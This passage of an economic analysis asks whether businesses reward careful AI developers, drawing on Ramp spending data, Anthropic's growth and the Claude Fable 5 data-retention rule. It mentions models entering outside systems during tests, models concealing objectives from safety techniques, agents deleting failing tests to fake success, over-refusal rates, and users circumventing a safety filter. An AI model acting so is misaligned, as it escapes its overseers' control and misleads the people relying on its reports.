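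Ramp's measures of adoption and spending sometimes give different results. In October the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's share didn't change, but Kharazian found that spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's by only 0.5%.

### Expensive models and cheap ones

The third premise would be hard to defend if businesses simply bought the most capable or the cheapest models, regardless of how careful the developers had been. Much of their spending does go to the most capable models. In October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models took 69.5% of AI spending on Ramp. But both developers also do a lot of safety work, so we can't tell from this figure whether buyers were choosing careful developers or capable models.

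Businesses use cheaper models for some tasks. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that some companies had set company-wide defaults that limited the use of top models, because standard models were good enough and cost less. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, partly because both developers cut prices.

Companies buying open models have also become more willing to buy Chinese ones. In December 2025 Tully and colleagues described enterprises as especially wary of Chinese open models, which made up only about 10% of enterprises' use of open models. By September 2026 Chinese models accounted for 89% of US enterprises' spending on open models, with Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone accounting for 61%. One of these figures measures use and the other spending, but the change is far too large for that difference to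 explain. Buyers quickly became less wary once good, cheap models were available. These purchases were still only about 4% of all spending on models, so they are weak evidence about the typical buyer.

### Do regulated industries stand out?

If costly errors and strict regulators make businesses want careful models, banks, insurers and hospitals should favour a careful developer more than other companies do. Among Ramp's customers, the information industry (which includes software and publishing) is the most likely to pay for AI, with finance and insurance close behind. FRED Blog ranked health care well below them, behind manufacturing and retail. Finance and health care are both heavily regulated, so regulation alone doesn't determine how readily an industry buys AI. The ranking doesn't separate one developer from another, so it doesn't show whether regulated industries favour careful ones.

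The best public evidence on developers is a remark by the economist Kharazian in May 2026. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp data* (2026), Kharazian said that Anthropic was already ahead in finance, technology and professional services, while OpenAI's lead among other firms was shrinking.

Anthropic's lead in finance is consistent with the claim, but the pattern across sectors fits demand for technical work at least as well as concern about regulators. Anthropic also led in technology, which is less regulated, while OpenAI led among "other firms", which presumably included hospitals. Ramp calls information, finance and professional services "technical sectors", and they also use the most AI.

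"Finance" is also a broad label. Kharazian described the top 1% of spenders as largely venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. A payments start-up may behave more like a software firm than like a bank. In a hypothetical sample of 100 financial firms, 30 are start-ups and 70 are banks and insurers. If 80% of the start-ups and 30% of the banks and insurers pay one developer, it has 45 customers. A rival paid by 40% of each group has 40. The first developer leads in finance, even though the rival has more customers among banks and insurers (28 against 21).

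Even the money that banks spend on AI may have little to do with regulated work. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If a bank pays for Claude mainly to help its programmers write code faster, that isn't evidence that it wants a careful model to explain loans to customers. Customer service and support, where wrong answers reach the public, made up 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expected those teams to be good candidates for cheaper and faster models, which would mean they weren't paying extra for a careful one.

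Andreessen Horowitz's survey shows that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic among large companies outside technology in early 2026. Twelve of the survey's 100 companies were in software and technology. Even if all 12 used OpenAI, at least 66 of the other 88 (75%) did too. At most 44 of the 88 (50%) used Anthropic, and that assumes none of the technology firms did.

That group was still a mixture of industries, with 15 financial companies and 10 in health care, too few to judge either industry separately. Even in a random sample, a figure based on 15 companies could easily be wrong by 25 percentage points. All 25 of these financial and health care companies might have used Anthropic's models, or hardly any of them.

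It's also unclear whether larger companies still prefer OpenAI. FRED Blog reported that AI adoption was spreading fastest among large and medium-sized businesses on Ramp, but didn't break this down by developer. Wang and colleagues cited a separate panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, but these figures are from before Anthropic took the lead on Ramp.

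Health care spending is particularly hard to trace to a model developer. Companies spent about $1.5 billion on specialised health care AI in 2025, including $600 million on scribes, which draft doctors' notes from their conversations with patients. The scribe's maker usually chooses the underlying model, so a hospital's demand for caution would reach the model developer only if the maker passed it on.

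Spending on finance software is more direct evidence about caution, and it points the other way. Tully and colleagues found that start-ups had won 91% of spending on AI applications for finance and operations. They argued that demands for accuracy had slowed established suppliers such as Intuit, so customers turned to newer companies that released products sooner. If so, careful suppliers lost business because they were slow, even in a field where mistakes are expensive. However, Menlo has invested in one of those start-ups, Numeric, and spending in this category was still small. Established suppliers did better in IT and data science, with 2026 shares of 91% and 88% respectively. Tully and colleagues thought this was because customers valued reliability and close integration over speed, although customers may also have stayed because leaving would be difficult.

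Ramp could test the premise more directly, since it now has data on spending by department as well as by industry and developer. It could leave out engineering teams and compare what banks, insurers and hospitals pay each developer with what retailers and manufacturers of similar size pay. If regulated firms gave Anthropic a clearly larger share of that spending, their programmers' preferences in coding tools would not explain the difference.

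## Whether caution explains Anthropic's growth

The argument's fourth premise is that Anthropic has grown because it is careful. Few people dispute the growth, since even Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found Anthropic gaining faster than its rivals. People disagree about whether equally capable but less careful models would have sold about as well.

### The case that care won customers

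Anthropic stresses safety in its appeal to investors. On the cover of its S-1, it links its legal form to its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It also describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can elect most of the board. The investment site inter.capital claims that this structure and a steady output of safety research have made Anthropic the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and health care, where buyers screen a supplier's governance before signing.

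There is less evidence from customers. Nick Johnston of Salesforce said that clients in finance and health care felt Claude was more secure, but his account is second-hand and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic. The S-1 also describes Anthropic's views on safety as a commercial risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic might be treated worse in government contracts.

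A better argument for the premise is that some of what buyers call coding ability may come from alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intend. An agent asked to make a failing software test pass could fix the bug or delete the test. Safety researchers want to stop models from deleting the test because a model that fakes success on small tasks might deceive people about important ones. Programmers also want to prevent this, since their software has to work.

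The argument that caution explains Anthropic's growth is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted hidden instructions much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan AI's competition, yet Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading developers' models were about equally reliable overall. Every developer also has a commercial reason to stop its agents from deleting tests, so Anthropic's extra care could explain its growth only if it improved the company's models more than that incentive alone would.

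Anthropic's prices also provide some support. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, published in March 2026, described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's Codex as roughly comparable. Codex was cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was turning away revenue because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Businesses were evidently paying for something the benchmarks didn't measure.

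Caution could explain Anthropic's growth. But Kharazian, who wrote the analysis, suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and the US senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude. Claude Code might also write better code in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or engineers might prefer the tool they already know.

### Rival explanations

The most common rival explanation is that Claude is good at writing code. Anthropic built this reputation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and strengthened it with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 in 2025. According to inter.capital, Claude handles between 42% and 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's models. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual spending on model developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Menlo concludes more generally that "money follows capability",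 because the leading developers' share of spending on deploying AI rose from 50% to 69%. But those developers include Google, which lost ground, so capability in this broad sense can't explain why Anthropic did so much better.

Others attribute Anthropic's growth to its early focus on selling to businesses, its place in Amazon's and Google's cloud catalogues, or its popularity with technical staff. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of growth.

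| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Caution | Gains follow safety announcements and are largest in regulated industries. Public failures cost sales. |
| Ability, especially in coding | Gains follow model launches and are largest among software firms. |
| Early focus on businesses | Gains come steadily from the start and are largest among big companies. |
| Cloud distribution | Gains come mainly from companies that buy through Amazon or Google. |
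| Popularity with technical staff | Start-ups and engineers buy first, and other companies follow. |

Cloud distribution can't fully explain Anthropic's growth, because many companies have started paying Anthropic directly. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose from one in 25 in early 2025 to more than two in five by October 2026, and Ramp's records leave out most purchases made through a cloud provider. Cloud distribution may still explain much of Anthropic's revenue, since nearly half of it came through cloud providers in 2025.

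Anthropic's early focus on businesses doesn't explain the timing of its growth. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that more than 80% of revenue came from business customers and that more than 1,000 of them spent over $1 million a year. But Anthropic was already selling to businesses in 2023, when Menlo put its share at 12%, and its fastest growth on Ramp came in early 2026. OpenAI still led among very large companies in Andreessen Horowitz's January survey. Selling to businesses was probably necessary for Anthropic's growth, but other developers do it too.

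Popularity with technical staff fits the pattern better. Kharazian described Anthropic's first enthusiasts as engineers and "the 'AI guy' on your team", and argued that the company used their support to reach everyone else. However, this mostly explains how Claude spread. The engineers could have liked it because of the code it wrote, its caution or their opinion of the company.

### When the gains came

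Several of Anthropic's largest adoption gains followed model launches. Ramp reported that Anthropic's adoption share rose by 3.6 percentage points in March 2025, soon after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Claude Code. It rose by another 2.1 points that October, just after the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Opus 4.5 came out in late November, the monthly gain grew to 2.8 points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.3 in March.

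Menlo reported that agent traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, tripled in the week after Opus 4.5 came out. The figure covers all companies' models, and Menlo has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic. But a slow change in reputation can't easily explain a jump within a week of a launch.

OpenAI may have benefited from a launch in the same way. Kharazian's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* reported that OpenAI's share rose by 1.5 points in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. But Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* had reported a gain of 1.7 points for OpenAI in July, without such a launch, though the August figures imply that Ramp later lowered that estimate. Developers also release models so often that almost any gain will follow a release.

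Anthropic's most visible act of restraint in this period came in February 2026, when it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes. It made its two largest gains in February and March. Kharazian thought a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department had sharpened the contrast between the companies. OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 points in February.

This is the best evidence on timing for the claim that restraint wins customers. But Anthropic's growth had already sped up in January, and the release of Opus 4.6 in early February could also explain the gains. A company that admired the refusal also wasn't necessarily looking for a careful model, since limits on military use don't make Claude less likely to misquote a bank's loan terms.

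Anthropic's growth in April 2026 is evidence against the idea that businesses reward predictability. Its adoption share rose 3.8 points that month, overtaking OpenAI's, while customers complained of frequent outages, usage limits and worse results. Ramp also found that a model update would triple the token cost of any prompt containing an image. However, adoption share includes new customers who hadn't yet experienced these problems, and older customers may have spent less.

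Cancellations are a more direct sign of whether caution earns loyalty. In January, Ramp found that Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about 4% of their business customers every month. At that rate, 39% would leave within a year. If customers valued Anthropic's caution, it should have lost a smaller share than OpenAI. However, new customers often cancel more readily than established ones, and Anthropic had more new customers, so the similar rates could hide somewhat greater loyalty to Anthropic.

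Ability doesn't fully explain Anthropic's growth either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Claude Fable 5 the best model ever to reach the market, but in its first month it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's. Fable 5 cost about twice as much, and Kharazian concluded that its extra performance wasn't worth the price to most businesses. Its safeguards may also have put some of them off.

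### Software firms and regulated firms

If caution explained Anthropic's growth, its lead should be larger in regulated industries than in software. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* shows the opposite for March 2026. In the information sector, which includes software, 63% of firms paid Anthropic and 54% paid OpenAI. The figures were 52% and 46% in finance, and 47% and 44% in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector, which would include health care, so inter.capital's description of Anthropic as the default choice there doesn't fit the businesses in Ramp's data.

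Anthropic's lead in finance is still notable because it trailed OpenAI by 4.6 points across all businesses at the time. Anthropic may lead in finance because banks and insurers value caution, and in software because firms there value coding ability, but the figures have a simpler explanation.

The type of investor behind a company was the best predictor of whether it paid for AI, better than its industry. Among venture-backed companies, 80% paid for AI, compared with 64% of those owned by private equity firms and 45% of the rest. Even in construction, 77% of venture-backed companies did. Anthropic led OpenAI among venture-backed companies by 66% to 59%. These start-ups could explain Anthropic's lead in both software and finance, even if compliance departments had no influence.

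Professional services are also hard to reconcile with the premise. Anthropic led by only three points in that sector, even though it includes law firms, which have paid some of the best-documented penalties for AI errors. But the sector also includes consultancies and other firms with less to fear from a wrong answer, so Anthropic's lead might be different among law firms alone.

### What Google and xAI add

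Menlo estimated that Google's share of API spending fell from 21% in late 2025 to 9% in September 2026. Caution could explain this only if Google's models had become less careful or its customers had started caring more about caution. Public tests provide little sign that the models became less careful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model most vulnerable to hidden instructions in Gray Swan AI's competition, but it came out in 2025, when Google's share was steady at 20% or 21%, so that weakness existed before the fall.

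Google probably didn't lose many customers, either. Menlo estimated that total spending on deploying AI was 5.4 times its 2025 level. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled (5.4 × 9/21 ≈ 2.3), while Anthropic's grew more than sevenfold (5.4 × 55/40 ≈ 7.4). A large part of the new money that went to Google's competitors paid for agents, especially coding agents, and Claude was strong in both. Google also includes Gemini in its office software at no extra charge, so some business use of Gemini would not appear as API spending.

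Google has since released stronger models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability. If enterprises spend more on more capable models, Google's share should recover now that its models are close to the top. It should also recover if they reward caution, because another Gemini 4 model had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' October test, so a recovery would not show which explanation is right.

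xAI, the maker of Grok, is a harder case for the premise. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, for which xAI apologised. That is about as clear a failure of brand safety as a company could have. In the same month, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid xAI rose from 0.6% to 1.5%. xAI also launched a new model that month, Grok 4, and the launch evidently attracted more businesses than the scandal drove away.

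The company now sells its models as SpaceXAI. Its share reached 4% in July 2026 and 6.3% in October, when it gained 2.2 points, more than any other developer. Kharazian attributed the growth to its coding tools, a popular consumer agent and its large supply of computing power, and thought it could follow the same path as Anthropic.

The growth figures don't rule out the possibility that xAI's share would be much larger if more businesses trusted it. But they do suggest that an embarrassing public record doesn't prevent rapid growth, at least for some uses. A retailer might refuse to put Grok in front of customers but let its programmers use it, since nobody outside the company would see Grok's output.

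Grok and Gemini also show that a model's readiness to refuse has little to do with sales. Both refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude did in tests by Weidener and colleagues, but one of their developers has since gained customers quickly while the other has lost market share.

### A test from the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases with their own models. A model that exceeds its permitted limits is unpredictable in a way that should worry businesses. If buyers reward predictability, Anthropic should have lost sales because of the disclosures.

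Anthropic's adoption share rose by only about 0.3 points in August, according to Ramp. Ramp's October figures imply that it did not change in September, while OpenAI's rose by 0.8 points, but that Anthropic's grew faster again in October. Over the three months, the two companies' shares grew by similar amounts, 1.3 points for Anthropic and 0.9 for OpenAI.

These figures rule out a mass departure but not a modest one. If a tenth of Anthropic's customers had left, its share would have dropped by more than four points. But if the disclosures had raised the monthly cancellation rate from 4% to 5%, they would have lowered its share by only about 0.4 points a month, which is less than the usual monthly change. A company that cut its spending on Claude by 90% would also still count as a customer.

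Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. In October, spending on Anthropic's tokens also grew more slowly than spending on OpenAI's.

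The slowdown has several possible explanations besides the penalty that the premise predicts. Mowshowitz blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', customers' objections to how Fable stores data, and perhaps the season. The average price of tokens was also falling, so customers could do more work without spending more. In August the heaviest spenders on Ramp cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7%, perhaps partly because many engineers were on holiday.

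Anthropic was also running out of new businesses to win on Ramp. By October, 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 56.8% paid for any AI, so Anthropic already had 79% of the businesses that paid for AI. Its share could not have kept growing rapidly for much longer, regardless of how its models behaved.

Inertia is a weaker explanation for the lack of a reaction. Ramp (2026) described the cost of switching between models as low and reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Customers who had moved so recently could presumably have moved again, but they would have had trouble finding a safer supplier. Google and Meta had confirmed incidents of their own. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* had covered a series of security incidents at OpenAI, yet in a later issue Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported that OpenAI had $10 billion in third-quarter revenue,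 more than half of it from businesses. If buyers thought every leading developer had the same problem, they could care a great deal about it and still stay with their current supplier.

Many buyers may also have thought the incidents irrelevant to their own work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. This suggests employees still direct and supervise most of the work, and they may expect to catch an agent that oversteps its limits.

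Anthropic's disclosures about what its models had done reflected badly on the models, but some customers might have thought better of the company for making them. Sales figures combine both reactions.

Demand for Claude and for Anthropic's shares remained strong in the autumn. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, October 2026) reported high spending in a market that Ramp's US data doesn't cover. In November, Rike and Buchanan reported that investors had applied for more shares than Anthropic was offering, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Those investors evidently didn't expect customers to leave in large numbers, though they may have been wrong or may have cared more about the technology's future than next year's sales.

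On balance, the test counts against the claim that businesses bought Claude mainly for its reputation for predictable models. If they had, a series of public failures, following months of complaints about outages, should have done visible damage. The test is much less informative about whether caution had a small effect, or whether it mattered a lot to the few customers who let agents work unsupervised.

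### Can buyers tell which model is safer?

Buyers may also have reacted weakly because they have no good way to compare models' safety. They can judge a model's speed in an afternoon, but measuring how often it invents facts about their own products takes weeks of testing. Rare but serious failures are the hardest to judge, because a buyer may never observe one. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't fully judge its quality even after using it, and protection against rare disasters largely fits that description.

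Suppose a bank is comparing two agents. One does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, and the other in one out of 100,000. The bank tries each agent on 3,000 tasks. The safer agent has a 97% chance of avoiding a disaster and the other has a 74% chance, so both will most likely look perfect. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster from the worse agent, the bank would have to run about 30,000 tasks and check them all.

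More testing won't help if models behave differently when someone is watching. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A hospital's purchasing department can't expect to measure alignment better than Anthropic, which can examine its models' inner workings and employs many researchers to do so.

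When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, the good ones may disappear from the market. For example, a careful model might be worth $10 per thousand queries to a hospital and cost $8 to provide, while a careless one is worth $4 and costs $3. If half the models on sale are careful but the hospital can't tell which, it will pay at most $7, the average value, for either. At that price, the careful developer loses $1 per thousand queries and has to cut its safety work or leave the market, even though the hospital would have paid $9 for a model it knew was careful.

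#### Reputation

Reputation partly solves this problem. A developer with a good name has something to lose, so buyers have a reason to trust it even when they can't inspect its models. Reputation probably matters most to first-time buyers, who have no experience of their own. By early 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of the first-time buyers on Ramp who chose between it and OpenAI. This is good evidence that its reputation attracts buyers, but that reputation could be for coding, style or popularity as much as for caution.

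A developer's reputation also lags behind changes in its conduct. Suppose a hospital is 80% confident that a developer is careful. The hospital believes that a careful developer has a 10% chance of a public incident in any year, and a careless one 30%. If the developer then quietly abandons its safety work, it still has a 70% chance of getting through the year without an incident. If it does, the hospital's confidence will rise to about 84%, even though the developer has become careless.

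If there is an incident, the hospital's confidence should fall to about 57%. But that assumes both kinds of developer are equally open. If careful developers report every incident and careless ones hide two thirds of theirs, each has a 10% chance of a public incident, and hearing of one should leave the hospital's confidence at 80%. Buyers who reacted calmly to Anthropic's disclosures may have reasoned roughly this way. Uneven disclosure also means that a developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them can seem no more careful than one that does neither.

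A developer's good reputation in one area can also lead buyers to trust it in areas where it hasn't earned that trust. A company might read that Anthropic refused the Pentagon and assume that Claude makes fewer mistakes in invoices. Buyers may also find a developer's public conduct hard to interpret. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's safety-minded brand with its record on legislation in California, where it opposed an AI safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a weaker one. The contrast is less damning than it sounds, because Anthropic said that the first bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs after legislators amended it. But few purchasing managers will follow a bill's history closely enough to judge.

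#### Outside tests and certificates

Independent tests can supply some of the knowledge buyers lack. A small clinic can't stage its own attacks on a dozen models, but it can read the results of Gray Swan AI's competition. Published tests work best for frequent, easily defined failures, such as false answers to factual questions. They are less useful for rare disasters. Their results may also be out of date by the time a company signs a contract, since developers replace their models every few months. A test of the model alone may also miss a filter the developer has put around it.

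A single number for ability is much easier to find than one for caution. Artificial Analysis ranks models by overall ability, and news outlets report when the leader changes. A comparable ranking of caution would have to combine refusals, false answers, overstepped limits and leaks, and the right weights would differ between buyers. Buyers who want both qualities may therefore choose mainly by ability because they can look it up, which would make caution seem less valuable to them than it is.

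Certification can simplify the choice further. An auditor checks a developer against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the buyer only has to ask for the certificate. But this kind of certificate covers the developer's procedures, such as whether it assesses risks and keeps records. It doesn't guarantee that a model makes few mistakes, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between two developers that both have one.

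A standard for the models themselves would be more useful. In September Rike and Buchanan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had held talks about forming a body to set safety standards. A common test that the developers don't control could let a careful developer prove its advantage and charge for it. The developers have less reason to want a test that ranks them against one another, and a body they run might settle for requirements all three already meet.

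## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard that business customers resisted

Buyers have trouble judging how safe a model is, but they quickly notice when a safeguard inconveniences them. The argument's fifth premise is that businesses reward a careful developer even for safeguards that burden customers to protect other people. The clearest test so far began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required customers to let the company store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Businesses in regulated industries objected, and within three months Anthropic was offering some of them an exemption.

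### What Anthropic stored, and why

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended zero data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate buyers, warned that the rule overrode existing contracts and that customers couldn't opt out.

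The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, and business customers kept zero data retention on older Claude models. A company could also allow storage in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero data retention in the others. A bank, for example, could have used Fable 5 on its public web pages while keeping loan files away from the model.

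By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored data. If an automated system flagged a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and the system logged each access in a record they could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data.

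Customers who bought Claude through Amazon had reason to be confused about where their data would go. In a launch notice quoted on the forum mirror Hacker Neus, Amazon warned that the data would leave its security boundary. Under Anthropic's later policy, data from Bedrock, Amazon's model service, stayed with Amazon. The difference matters to a company that chose Bedrock because it already trusted Amazon.

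Anthropic made the rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect these attempts.

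In other attacks, every request looks harmless on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many engineers ask each of these questions for good reasons, but the combination is more suspicious.

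There is evidence that attackers work this way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic documented the operation in a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026. But according to that report, only one misuse case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another (Anthropic, 2026). The operation must therefore have used older Claude models, which the rule didn't cover.

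The rule could still be useful. Fable 5 was new, other safeguards may have stopped attackers, and the report covered only the most notable cases. But Anthropic was asking customers to accept a burden mainly because of what a stronger model might make possible, before there was much public evidence that the model had caused harm.

### Risky requests go to an older model

Fable 5 has a second safeguard that can burden the buyer. A filter can block requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The user sees a notice when this happens. Forrester reported that Anthropic estimated this happens in under 5% of sessions and had set the filter cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests.

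The filter probably affected legitimate work in fewer sessions than that, because some of the blocked requests were presumably dangerous. Anthropic's estimate doesn't separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones. It is also an average, and the interruptions probably affect few people. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions a day, 50 of them run by its security and biology teams, and the filter steps in during 40 sessions. If all 40 belong to those two teams, they lose Fable 5 in four out of five sessions, while everyone else uses it without interruption.

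A handover is better for these teams than a refusal because they still get an answer, but the answer comes from a cheaper model that they could have bought instead. Forrester also pointed out that customers depend on the filter but cannot adjust it, and predicted that security staff would soon share prompts that get round it.

### Withdrawal, return and the question of who made the rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It withdrew the model on the evening of 12 June because of the US government's export-control directive, and restored it on 1 July. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warned regulated businesses that the 30-day rule still applied after the model's return. On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper.

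Accounts differ on whether Anthropic or the government imposed the retention rule. The timing points clearly to Anthropic, because the rule took effect at launch, three days before the government intervened. Anthropic also wrote in September that it had introduced the rule itself, and it later granted exemptions on its own authority.

The confusion is understandable, because the government forced the same model off the market within days, and a White House executive order had recently set up a voluntary scheme that also involved a 30-day period. That scheme was for developers to share new models with the government before release, while Anthropic's rule concerned storing customers' conversations afterwards. Forrester noted that the two periods matched and suggested that safety monitoring and possible government access were now closely related ideas.

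Since Anthropic acted alone, customers could compare it with developers that hadn't done the same. If the government had required storage from every developer, customers would have had no reason to prefer a rival, and their complaints would have been little evidence of how they treat a developer that chooses to be careful.

### Who stayed away

The best-known company to restrict Fable 5 was Microsoft, which also resells it. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), an unsigned article, reported that the day after the model launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the restriction to the retention rule. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, so it had less to lose than most companies by doing without a Claude model.

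Willing reported that financial institutions, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the model because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law. This probably overstates the legal obstacle. EU law allows a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract. In the US, Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells organisations with patient records to use an arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't require immediate deletion.

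The practical obstacles were more convincing. When a bank lets another company hold its data, it may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and check how that company stores and audits the data. Anthropic also heard from customers whose rules allow only people with clearance, such as their own staff, to read certain material, including privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers don't have that clearance.

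Nobody has published a count of the organisations that declined Fable 5, or of those that had zero data retention to begin with. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the model difficult to use under the rule. The payments company Stripe said the system Anthropic later developed would let it use these models, which suggests it had not been using them for at least some of its work.

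Proponents of the claim expect these industries to reward caution most. Buyers in these industries objected partly over predictability, because a contract term they had negotiated suddenly didn't apply to the best model. OpenAI took advantage of this in August by telling customers it had heard their need for predictability about how it would protect their content.

### What Ramp's July figures can tell us

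Ramp found that Fable 5 sold slowly in its first full month back on the market.

| Model, July 2026 | Share of its developer's tokens | Share of spending on its developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 25% | 23% |

The dollar gap is smaller than it appears in the table because these businesses spent more on Anthropic's models overall. Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much as Sol. Its tokens cost about twice as much, so businesses must have bought a little over a third as many.

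Price is the most obvious explanation and the only one Ramp gives. Anthropic's customers had to pay a large premium for its top model, while OpenAI's customers on average paid none. Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of the spending but only 6% of the tokens, so each token cost about twice the average for Anthropic's other models. Sol's tokens cost about 10% less than the average for OpenAI's other models.

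The retention rule can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If some of Anthropic's customers didn't use Fable 5 at all because of the rule, and the rest used it as readily as OpenAI's customers used Sol, the customers who refused would have to account for 76% of Anthropic's tokens to bring Fable 5's overall share down to 6%. If they accounted for 30%, Fable 5's share of the other customers' tokens would have been about 8.6%, still far below Sol's 25%.

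The rule may still have had a larger effect than Ramp could detect. Ramp's sample leaned towards technology companies, and Ramp thought actual adoption of Fable 5 was probably even lower. Banks and hospitals were more likely to object to stored prompts, so a sample with few of them would understate the effect.

Other causes could have held Fable 5 back. The model had just been unavailable for almost three weeks, and some customers may have hesitated to build on it again. Some security teams may have disliked the handovers. Opus 5 could have drawn customers away, but only in the last week of July. The company-wide defaults that Ramp later reported also steered staff away from top models, regardless of the developer's data policy.

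Sales after September don't isolate the rule's effect either, because Anthropic changed several things at once. It launched Fable 5.1 and said it was responding to feedback on price, retention and safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced price cuts over the previous month.

Anthropic could measure the effect of ending the rule by comparing customers who had zero data retention with those who didn't. Suppose Fable models' share of tokens rose from 1% to 12% in the first group and from 8% to 13% in the second. Both groups got the new model and the lower prices, so those changes would explain about 5 points of the first group's 11-point increase. Ending the rule would explain the other 6, provided that price and ability mattered equally to both groups.

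### Anthropic expected to lose business

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called storage essential for catching attacks spread over several requests.

The report was a forecast, and it also helped Anthropic present itself as principled. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason not to tell investors that its policies may lose it customers, so the admission deserves some weight. It is also consistent with the S-1's later warning that the company's views on safety carry commercial risk, and with Mowshowitz's view that Fable's data storage helped to slow revenue growth.

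The warning about competitors closely matches what Askell and colleagues described in 2019. The same safeguard puts a developer at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt it, because customers can switch to them. OpenAI offered such an alternative about a week after the risk report. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible API customers could use its most advanced models without letting OpenAI store their prompts or outputs.

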